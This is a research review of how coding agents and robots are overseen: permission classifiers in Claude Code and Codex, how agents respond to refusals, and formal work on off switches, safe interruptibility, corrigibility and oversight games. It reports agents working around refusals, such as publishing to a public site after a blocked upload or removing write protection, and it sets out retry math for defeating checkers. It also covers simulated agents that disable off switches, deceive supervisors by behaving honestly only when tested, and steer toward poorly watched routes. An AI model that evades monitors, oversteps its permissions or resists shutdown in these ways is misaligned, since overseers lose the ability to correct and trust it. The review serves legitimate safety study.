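In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

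Ou's gateway makes the same kind of inference when it treats approval for one folder as approval for the folder next to it. Generalizing from past answers reduces the number of questions, but it also produces this type of error, and the harm depends on how much more damage the new action can do than the approved one. Salerno and colleagues found in interviews that practitioners would accept a permission for one task or environment and reject the same permission in another, which suggests that people don't generalize so freely.

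By November 2026, Claude Code's rules required more specific consent. According to Anthropic, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. A prohibition is much easier to give, since "don't push" blocks every matching action until the user lifts it.

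The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken approval usually does more harm than a mistaken refusal. But the classifier finds these prohibitions by rereading the conversation, so a prohibition is lost if Claude Code removes the message containing it when shortening a long conversation to save space. The competence-aware planner had the same problem with refusals. In both cases, the solution is to record them separately, which a Claude Code user can do by writing a deny rule.

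Neither company has published a later result that is directly comparable with the 17%. Anthropic's August comparison with human testers used clearly dangerous commands, so the classifier's 89% catch rate is weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes about consent. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, but they used synthetic cases.

The outside study found much higher miss rates. Its researchers collected actions that exceeded the user's authorization and gave them to each product's checker, first with the usual request and then with an explicit statement of what the user had authorized.

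| Product | Overreaching actions tested | Missed, usual request | Missed, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

False alarms also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%. The samples are small and the cases differ from the companies' own, so the miss rates are not comparable with the companies' 17% or 9.7%. The improvement is more informative because both conditions were tested on the same actions. Checking with a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict.

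These results suggest that the checkers' main problem is unclear authorization rather than lack of ability. In ordinary use, though, someone has to state the scope. If the user's instruction was vague, only the user knows what it was meant to cover, so the agent may have to ask.

### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent that has been refused can stop, ask the user or look for another route. *AC4A* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, turns these options into settings. The agent can ask for the missing permission, suggest a way to proceed without it, or present the permission it thinks it needs and wait for confirmation. In a fourth setting, the system grants the permissions automatically while the agent retries. According to the paper, this is suitable only for experiments or for cases where a later audit is enough.

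Claude Code and Codex both give the agent the reason for a refusal and let it continue. Many refusals may be mistakes, so stopping the agent each time would bring back the interruptions the classifier was meant to remove. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, according to Anthropic.

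When an action fails or is refused, the alternative an agent tries can be worse. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes agents that removed a file's write protection to complete an edit that the system had refused.

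Both companies therefore tell the agent not to work around a refusal. OpenAI instructs Codex not to seek the same outcome by indirect means, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a review of the software that connects models to tools, warns that a refusal message that says only "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It proposes that the message identify who or what refused and make clear that the action didn't happen.

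Because an agent may not follow these instructions, the products also limit the number of refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends its current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Without a limit, an agent can get past a fairly accurate checker by trying repeatedly. If the checker misses 17% of overreaching attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Mistakes about similar attempts are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but an agent that varies its method may still find a version that passes.

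False alarms alone would rarely bring an agent to the limits, because at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 refusals. When an agent does reach a limit, probably either it is overreaching or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says the latter is the usual cause. A person can help in either case. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats the right number of refusals as an open question.

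An agent running unattended has no one to hand control to. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached a limit. By November, according to Anthropic, it instead refused the action and let the agent keep working. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but the limit no longer stops repeated attempts.

Both products also have explicit rules for unanswered requests, which the competence-aware system lacks. If Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, the terminal prompts the user for approval even in auto mode, and treats two minutes without an answer as a no. After three unanswered requests, it refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. Codex distinguishes a review that times out from a refusal, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

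A user may also want to reverse a refusal. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action that Auto-review refused, and the reviewer takes this approval into account but can still say no. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes three episodes in which a product blocked an action that the person had clearly authorized and offered no workable way to override the block. In a related case, a checker rejected the user's consent because it had arrived through the output of another task. Strict rules about what counts as consent prevent some of the errors behind the 17%, but they also cause failures like this one.

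### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

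Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or, in the terms used earlier, from approval to supervision. Approving fewer actions would by itself lead to some increase in interruptions, because a user who approves every action can say no at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike working this way may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

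In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore useful supervision, but the study didn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed. Longer turns are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

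Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Only 11% of its stops were to request approval. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). With most of these questions, Claude uses the person as a source of information, as the agent does in the POMDP models. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

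The February figures may no longer describe typical use because interactive sessions now start in auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Claude may therefore ask fewer of the questions that Anthropic had called an important form of oversight, including those that could clarify a vague instruction before the classifier has to interpret it.

### Which questions to keep

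People want an agent to ask before some tasks more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Wish for approval | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Email a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
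| Find a payment deadline | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Plan a schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Recommend an internship | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. One had explicitly told the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the person objects that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well.

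The researchers had rated the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet it was the task for which students least wanted the agent to ask for approval. The researchers suggest that students wanted more control over the email because it was irreversible and someone else would see it. The comparison can't establish this, because in the submission task the agent only gave advice, which students could check before submitting anything. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the distrust may reflect the quality of the work. Each student rated only one email, so their answers don't show whether they would still read the fiftieth draft carefully.

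The case for removing most prompts is based on how users respond to them. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of requests, and the figure was 97% by August. Some Codex users, like some Claude Code users, also write rules that are far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and that one had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections turned off. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt it and may have differed in other ways.

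There is still reason to have people review irreversible actions. A user who sees a bad edit can interrupt the agent and restore the file, but interrupting after an email has gone out achieves nothing. Irreversible actions are also rare enough that approving them need not be a burden. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would ask for approval four times. If it instead asked about every action that went outside the sandbox, which was 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot, it would ask 36 times.

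How much harm those four requests would prevent depends on how well people answer them. Suppose an automated check lets through 17 of every 100 overreaching actions and a person then reviews those 17. If the person catches 5%, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its classifier had allowed, about 16 still get through. If the person catches 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's study, about 7 do. The higher rate is more plausible for an email than for an unfamiliar shell command, because the sender can judge whether the email says what they meant. The user is also well placed to catch the classifier's typical mistake, because it concerns what the user intended. No study has yet tested people who receive only a few requests, all about irreversible actions.

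The evidence favours removing routine prompts and keeping a person's approval for actions that can't be undone, with a readable preview of what will happen. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers use). But irreversible actions are hard to identify reliably. Claude Code's special check for critical deletions covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, although other commands can delete the same directories. Users can write rules that make Claude Code ask before running other commands, but each rule matches a command's text, not its effect. A differently written command with the same effect would go to the classifier instead.

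## Whether a planner has reason to accept or avoid being overruled

A planner that penalizes overrides will look for plans with fewer of them. It can reduce overrides by choosing better actions, or by acting where the supervisor is less likely to notice a bad one.

In the worked crossing, a supervised attempt has a total cost of 13.5, including 1.5 for a 15% chance of an override that costs 10. Suppose the autonomy profile κ permits only supervised crossings, and a detour that adds 1 leads to a second crosswalk. The camera picture is poor there, so the operator overrides only 2% of attempts. The expected cost of overrides falls from 1.5 to 0.2, which brings the total to 13.2 with the detour included, so the robot takes it. If both crosswalks are equally dangerous, then in every 100 attempts, 13 now go ahead that the operator would have stopped at the first crosswalk.

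If the override rate were 2% because the second crosswalk was safer, the detour would be a good plan. The calculation would be the same, because the response model contains the probability of an override but not the reason for it.

The autonomy profile doesn't prevent this, because it limits the level at which the robot may carry out each action, and the robot crosses under supervision in both places, as κ requires. A designer could require approval for the detour, or add the expected harm of unnoticed mistakes to the cost of crossing there. Either measure works only for routes the designer knows are poorly watched.

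Systems that learn from takeovers can go wrong in a similar way. Luo and colleagues' method, *RLIF*, penalizes the step before each takeover and uses no other reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested it on a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground. Only the best policy avoids every intervention when a supervisor intervenes on any action that differs from the best one. But many useless policies also avoid intervention if the supervisor blocks only one dangerous action, and the penalty does not favor useful ones.

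Pronovost and colleagues' alternative starts from a policy that already captures part of the task, and penalizes departures from it as well as interventions. Their lander then learned to land, and the method did better than *RLIF* across several simulated tasks, most clearly when interventions carried little information. It gives the agent a reason to do the task, but each intervention still counts as a loss, so the agent can still favor routes where it is poorly watched.

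### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot gains by leaving a person able to stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It wants to maximise that value but is unsure what U is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The value of deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

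Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If Δ is positive, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

The result depends on the person's answer being linked to U. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 7, and the person allows 80% of actions whatever their value. Waiting for the person's answer is then worth 5.6, so the robot should act at once. The competence-aware planner models people in roughly this way, since a refusal doesn't change its estimate of the crossing. It asks only because it isn't allowed to cross alone under κ.

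If the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. A robot with this uncertainty should accept a veto, because the person vetoes only harmful actions.

People make mistakes, so suppose a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 20, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e whether the action is good or bad. If the action is good with probability 0.6, the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20, or 6 − 14e. The table gives the expected values for this action and for one that is good with probability 0.9.

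| Option | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, free of charge | 6 − 14e | 9 − 11e |
| Defer, if a question costs 1 | 5 − 14e | 8 − 11e |

For the doubtful action, deferring is best if the person errs less than about 43% of the time. For the likelier action, the limit is about 18%, or about 9% if asking a question carries a penalty of 1.

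When asking carries no penalty, these limits are the error rates at which the person's answer stops changing what the robot does. The robot would otherwise stop rather than take the doubtful action, so only an approval can change that choice, while only a refusal can stop it from taking the action that is more likely to be good. If the person errs 10% of the time, a refusal lowers the probability that this second action is good from 90% to 50%, the expected value falls to −5, and the robot should stop. If the person errs 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 69%. Going ahead is then worth about 0.8 on average, so the robot would prefer not to give the person a veto.

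As the robot learns, it has less reason to defer. Once it is 99% sure that an action is good, deferring is best only if the person errs less than 2% of the time. If asking a question carries a penalty of 1, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth asking.

Some of the reviewers measured in studies catch enough bad actions to make deferring worthwhile, and others do not. In Yan's study, people blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and refused about 6% of the required ones. At those rates, deferring on the 90% action is worth 7.65, which beats acting alone if asking carries no penalty but not if the penalty is 1. If reviewers instead catch 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and wrongly refuse at the same rate as in Yan's study, deferring is worth 6.73, so the robot would act alone even with no penalty for asking.

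Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person allows 73% of the good actions in the example and 12% of the bad ones. Deferring is then the best option for the doubtful action, with a value of 3.4. For the action that is more likely to be good, deferring has a value of 6.3, which is less than the 7 for acting.

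Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident robot treats a competent adult the same way. If a robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only when the person never errs.

In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The game also assumes that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting them, and then deciding for itself.

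Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and gives an override no value as evidence or correction. For such an agent, the possibility of an override lowers the expected success of almost any goal. Clark argues that a goal of human welfare wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid being overruled, since an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone, for instance by becoming indispensable. Even harm to the overseers might count for little. If the goal is the simple sum of a million people's welfare and ten of them hold the veto, those ten account for about 1 part in 100,000 of the total, assuming the harm affects no one else. Clark concedes that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain of its goal.

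### When the robot thinks the person is mistaken

A robot that allows for human error will sometimes do better by disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a repeated game where a person orders an action at each step. The robot knows the features of every action but not how much the person values each feature. It estimates those values from past orders, then takes the action that looks best, even if the person ordered a different one.

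The best possible robot provably follows every order only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person does make mistakes, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns what the person wants, it comes to follow only correct orders. Its advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

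The proof assumes that the robot knows every feature the person cares about. Simulated robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the models did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, and they still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

The campus robot has this weakness because it can't measure visibility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a crossing being good and estimates that the operator errs 20% of the time. By the earlier calculation, it would overrule a refusal, for an expected gain of 0.8. But if the operator refused because the view was blocked, the crossing is worth −20. The robot may also have overestimated the operator's error rate, because without visibility data, sound refusals at blocked crosswalks look like random mistakes.

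Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their experiment). For each order, it estimates from that order alone which preferences would make the order most likely, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those preferences. A robot with a complete model should nearly always agree. Suppose three routes score −1, 0 and 1 on every feature in the model. No set of preferences makes the middle route the single best choice, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something else. If such disagreements are common, the robot continues to obey.

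In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of robots with complete models. The simulated people made errors according to a formula, so the results don't show how well the test would work with real operators. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

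### When the agent knows something the person does not

Even a person who always reasons well can give a wrong answer for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the agent each see only part of the situation.

In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth zero.

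| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average value is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is +2. The expected value over all four combinations is 1.

The pair's expected value rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused. Legacy code still fails on version 2.0, as it does when the agent always asks. Always giving the user a veto therefore lowers the expected value, even though the user reasons perfectly and shares the agent's aim.

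Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer, at no loss, to a person who knows everything it knows. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, a better-informed user can lead the agent to defer less, the opposite of what a designer would expect. In a variant with three system versions, when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is always to ask. When the user knows the full number, the expected value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the best plan has the agent run one type of code without asking.

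One remedy is for the agent to tell the person what it knows. If every request stated the code type, the user could refuse both harmful combinations, and always asking would have an expected value of 2. This supports the case for readable previews in approval requests. But the disclosure has to be complete. Garber and colleagues show that letting the agent send slightly more information, but not all of it, can make deferring less attractive.

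Their results also assume that asking a question carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that both parties want the same thing. The payoffs may omit something the person cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff isn't always the one a designer should want. A user might accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to be certain nothing runs without permission.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

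The off-switch game relies on the robot having sound beliefs about its own errors and the person's. Another approach keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns to value.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor work, but it has learned the operator's habits as if they were part of the task.

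Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Two standard learning algorithms differ on this point. Both update the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of what follows:

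- Q-learning uses the highest estimated value of any action available next.
- Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

When the operator forces the warehouse robot to stop, Q-learning still values the trip at 1, the value of the box the robot could have carried. Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, which comes to 0.5 if we ignore later rewards. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

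The guarantee applies to the long run and requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted at the same place would prevent that. In the proof, some stop commands therefore fail at random during learning, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. Under one permitted schedule, the failure rate after t steps is c ÷ ln(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of stop commands would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes stop commands more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. If the agent is a robot that works near real traffic, a designer would probably do this part of the learning in simulation.

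*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The model covers both overrides and faults such as a damaged motor.

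They distinguish two ways in which an agent can avoid such changes. It can steer towards states where people constrain it less, as the delivery robot does with its detour. Or it can shape its own behaviour so as not to trigger the constraint, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. Which of these an agent learns depends on its algorithm:

- Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa learn neither, because they value actions as if nobody would change them.
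- Ordinary Sarsa can learn to steer towards less constrained states. It takes account of future changes to its actions but not of a change to the present one.
- Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can learn both.

One experiment offered agents a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real attempt, a supervisor tested how the agent would behave in the simulation. If it cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. In one further test, the agent could disable its off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic.

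| Algorithm | Task with a supervisor | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to cheat, supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly in the simulation, cheats in reality | Yes | No |

The agents that left the off switch alone earned the least in the supervised task, but they made their intention to cheat obvious. Evolution strategies earned the most by deceiving the supervisor. The whisky test shows that an agent that disregards overrides may also disregard damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes avoid this by treating damage as part of the environment and overrides as changes to the agent's actions.

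These were small simulated worlds, but researchers still use the framework. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, treats it as the closest formal model of the interruptions drones face.

The competence-aware planner includes overrides in its costs and transition probabilities, so it can have both incentives to avoid them. If it ignored overrides, it would calculate a total of 12 for the first crosswalk and 13 for the second, so the robot would have no reason to take the detour. But it would also stop saving the operator's time. At a crosswalk where the operator overrides 90% of attempts, the planner would still calculate 12 for a supervised crossing, when the true total is 21.

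A designer could ignore overrides when the planner chooses a route and count them when it chooses a level of autonomy. At the crosswalk with 90% overrides, the robot would then let the operator drive, for a total of 17. The autonomy profile already protects the choice of level, but the route has no protection. Neither paper tests this split, which would make the robot keep using routes where people have good reason to intervene.

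An agent that ignores overrides when it learns also loses the information they contain. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing about the value of the crossing from being stopped, and will attempt it again as soon as it is free to.

### Making acceptance part of the goal

A corrigible agent accepts correction and doesn't try to prevent it, but forbidding an agent to resist can push it towards other forms of resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows this with an agent that must pass a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. With no added penalty or reward, the agent walks straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer penalizes refusal, the agent presses the button first. If the designer rewards acceptance, it goes back over the tile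 to trigger more requests.

Hudson's method changes what the agent earns for each choice. It works in three steps:

1. The agent gains the option to refuse a correction at no cost, so it never needs a costlier way to prevent one.
2. For each action, the agent immediately receives the total reward that it would expect under its original goal if it refused all corrections. It receives this amount whether or not it refuses, and later rewards no longer count.
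3. It receives a small bonus for accepting.

With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices compare as follows.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, an agent that couldn't refuse would press the button, since 8 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts any request. Hudson proves that the method makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance before a correction arrives. The main exceptions are goals that include their own survival as an end in itself. The proof also assumes that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action.

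The method needs good predictions of what would happen if the agent refused. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking corrections when doing so doesn't set back its goals, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that such interference sets them back at least slightly. The method worked in small simulated worlds. In a separate test, prompt instructions alone greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the prompts didn't change the goals the models had learned in training.

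Unlike the off-switch game, this approach doesn't require an agent that already aims to serve the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about what people want. It gives the agent separate goals in strict order of priority, including one that keeps the off switch working, so success at the task can't compensate for disabling the switch.

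Researchers disagree about whether an agent may ever invite a shutdown. One common formulation of the shutdown problem requires that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a press, on the grounds that encouraging a shutdown may not be undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Without the ban, the delivery robot could draw the operator's attention to a doubtful crossing, even though that makes an override more likely. A planner that treats an override only as a penalty would have a reason not to alert the operator.

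*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning process, where it can't tamper with them. It also recommends graded responses, from slowing an agent down to ending its run, and making whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary. Such mechanisms make a stop command work once somebody gives it, but at the second crosswalk the operator can't see well enough to know when to give it. The operator could watch that crosswalk more closely, but in the models above the person decides only whether to intervene. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds the decision about when to apply oversight.

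## A game in which agent and human both choose how much oversight to use

In the competence-aware system, a person's attention is part of a fixed response model, so an operator who reads only half the requests appears as one who seldom refuses. But operators also choose how closely to check requests. An operator who has approved 50 good crossings may decide to stop looking, and may start again if the robot begins to ask about stranger ones. The robot's best plan and the operator's best choice then depend on each other.

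Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model the two choices together. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Oversight only when both choose it

The agent follows a trained policy that no longer changes. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the agent either plays (carries out the action on its own) or asks. At the same time, without seeing the agent's choice, the person either trusts or oversees.

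| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the system down |

A review happens in only one of the four cases. Overman and Bayati make the choices simultaneous because people can't watch every decision as it comes up, and in practice decide beforehand whether to pay attention. If the person always oversees and can only permit the action or switch the agent off, a one-step version of the game becomes the off-switch game. But this agent asks because the rewards make asking worthwhile, and unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be unsure of what the person wants.

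### One score for two players

This is a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several players. The next state and each player's reward depend on every player's actions. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Learning in such games can go round in circles, because each player's improvement may spoil the other's. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study a class of games where this doesn't happen. A Markov potential game has a single common score, the potential Φ. Whenever one player changes policy and the others don't, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's value therefore has two parts:

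- agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's policy
- person's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's policy

Neither player can affect the second part of their own value, so a player who increases their own value also raises the common score. Leonardos and colleagues prove that players who each adjust their own policy in small steps, without coordinating, get as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium. Under the paper's bounds, halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds if the players can calculate the adjustments exactly, and 64 times as many if they estimate them from experience.

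A designer can't identify these games by checking one state at a time. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, player A earns 2 in the first state and player B earns 2 in the second, whatever either of them does. The players have no conflict within a state, but their actions determine which state comes next, so they compete over that, and the game as a whole has no potential. The simplest way to guarantee a potential is to give both players the same reward; Φ is then the value they share.

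### When more autonomy can't hurt the person

Overman and Bayati's first theorem covers an agent that switches from asking to playing at one state. If the game is a Markov potential game and the ask-burden assumption holds, a switch that doesn't lower the agent's value can't lower the person's value either. The ask-burden assumption is that the second part of the person's value doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. Roughly, this means that nobody benefits from merely being asked.

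The proof is short. Suppose that the switch raises the agent's value by 2.

1. The person's policy hasn't changed, so neither has the part of the agent's value that depends on it. The whole gain must come from Φ, which has risen by 2.
2. The person's value includes the same Φ, so it also gains 2 from this source.
3. The rest of the person's value depends on the agent's policy, which has changed. By the ask-burden assumption, this part is no lower than before. If being spared the request is worth 1, the person gains 3 in total.

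Without the assumption, the last step can fail. A reviewer who earns 3 for every request would lose 1 overall.

The theorem compares playing with asking, assuming the person's habits stay the same. If an operator always trusts the robot, a request never changes what it does, so dropping the request saves effort and leaves nobody worse off. The theorem holds in that case even if the robot drives into traffic at every crossing.

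When the agent and the person have the same reward, the theorem is true almost by definition, because their values are the same number and whatever raises one raises the other. Overman and Bayati call the result straightforward in this setting. It would hold under any rules about who may intervene, so the protection has to come from the shared reward, and therefore from whoever decides what that reward penalizes.

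### Rewards that differ

The theorem is more informative when the players have separate rewards, but its conditions are then hard to meet. Overman and Bayati describe one arrangement that satisfies the ask-burden assumption, in which every review shuts the system down, only the person bears the burden of a request, and letting the proposed action go ahead is worth at least as much to the person as to the agent.

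That last condition excludes the conflict a designer would worry about most. Suppose an action is worth 5 to the agent and −5 to the person, who oversees half the time and loses 1 whenever the agent asks. If the agent plays instead of asking, it gains 2.5 and the person loses 1.5.

Overman and Bayati also prove two weaker results for players whose interests are close but not identical. In the first, the two players' values never differ by more than D. If the agent gains more than 2D by playing, the person gains too. With D = 3, if the agent gains 7, the person gains at least 1, but if the agent gains only 4, the person could lose 2.

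In the second, each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most m at every step. A switch to playing that benefits the agent then lowers the person's value by no more than:

4m ÷ (1 − γ)

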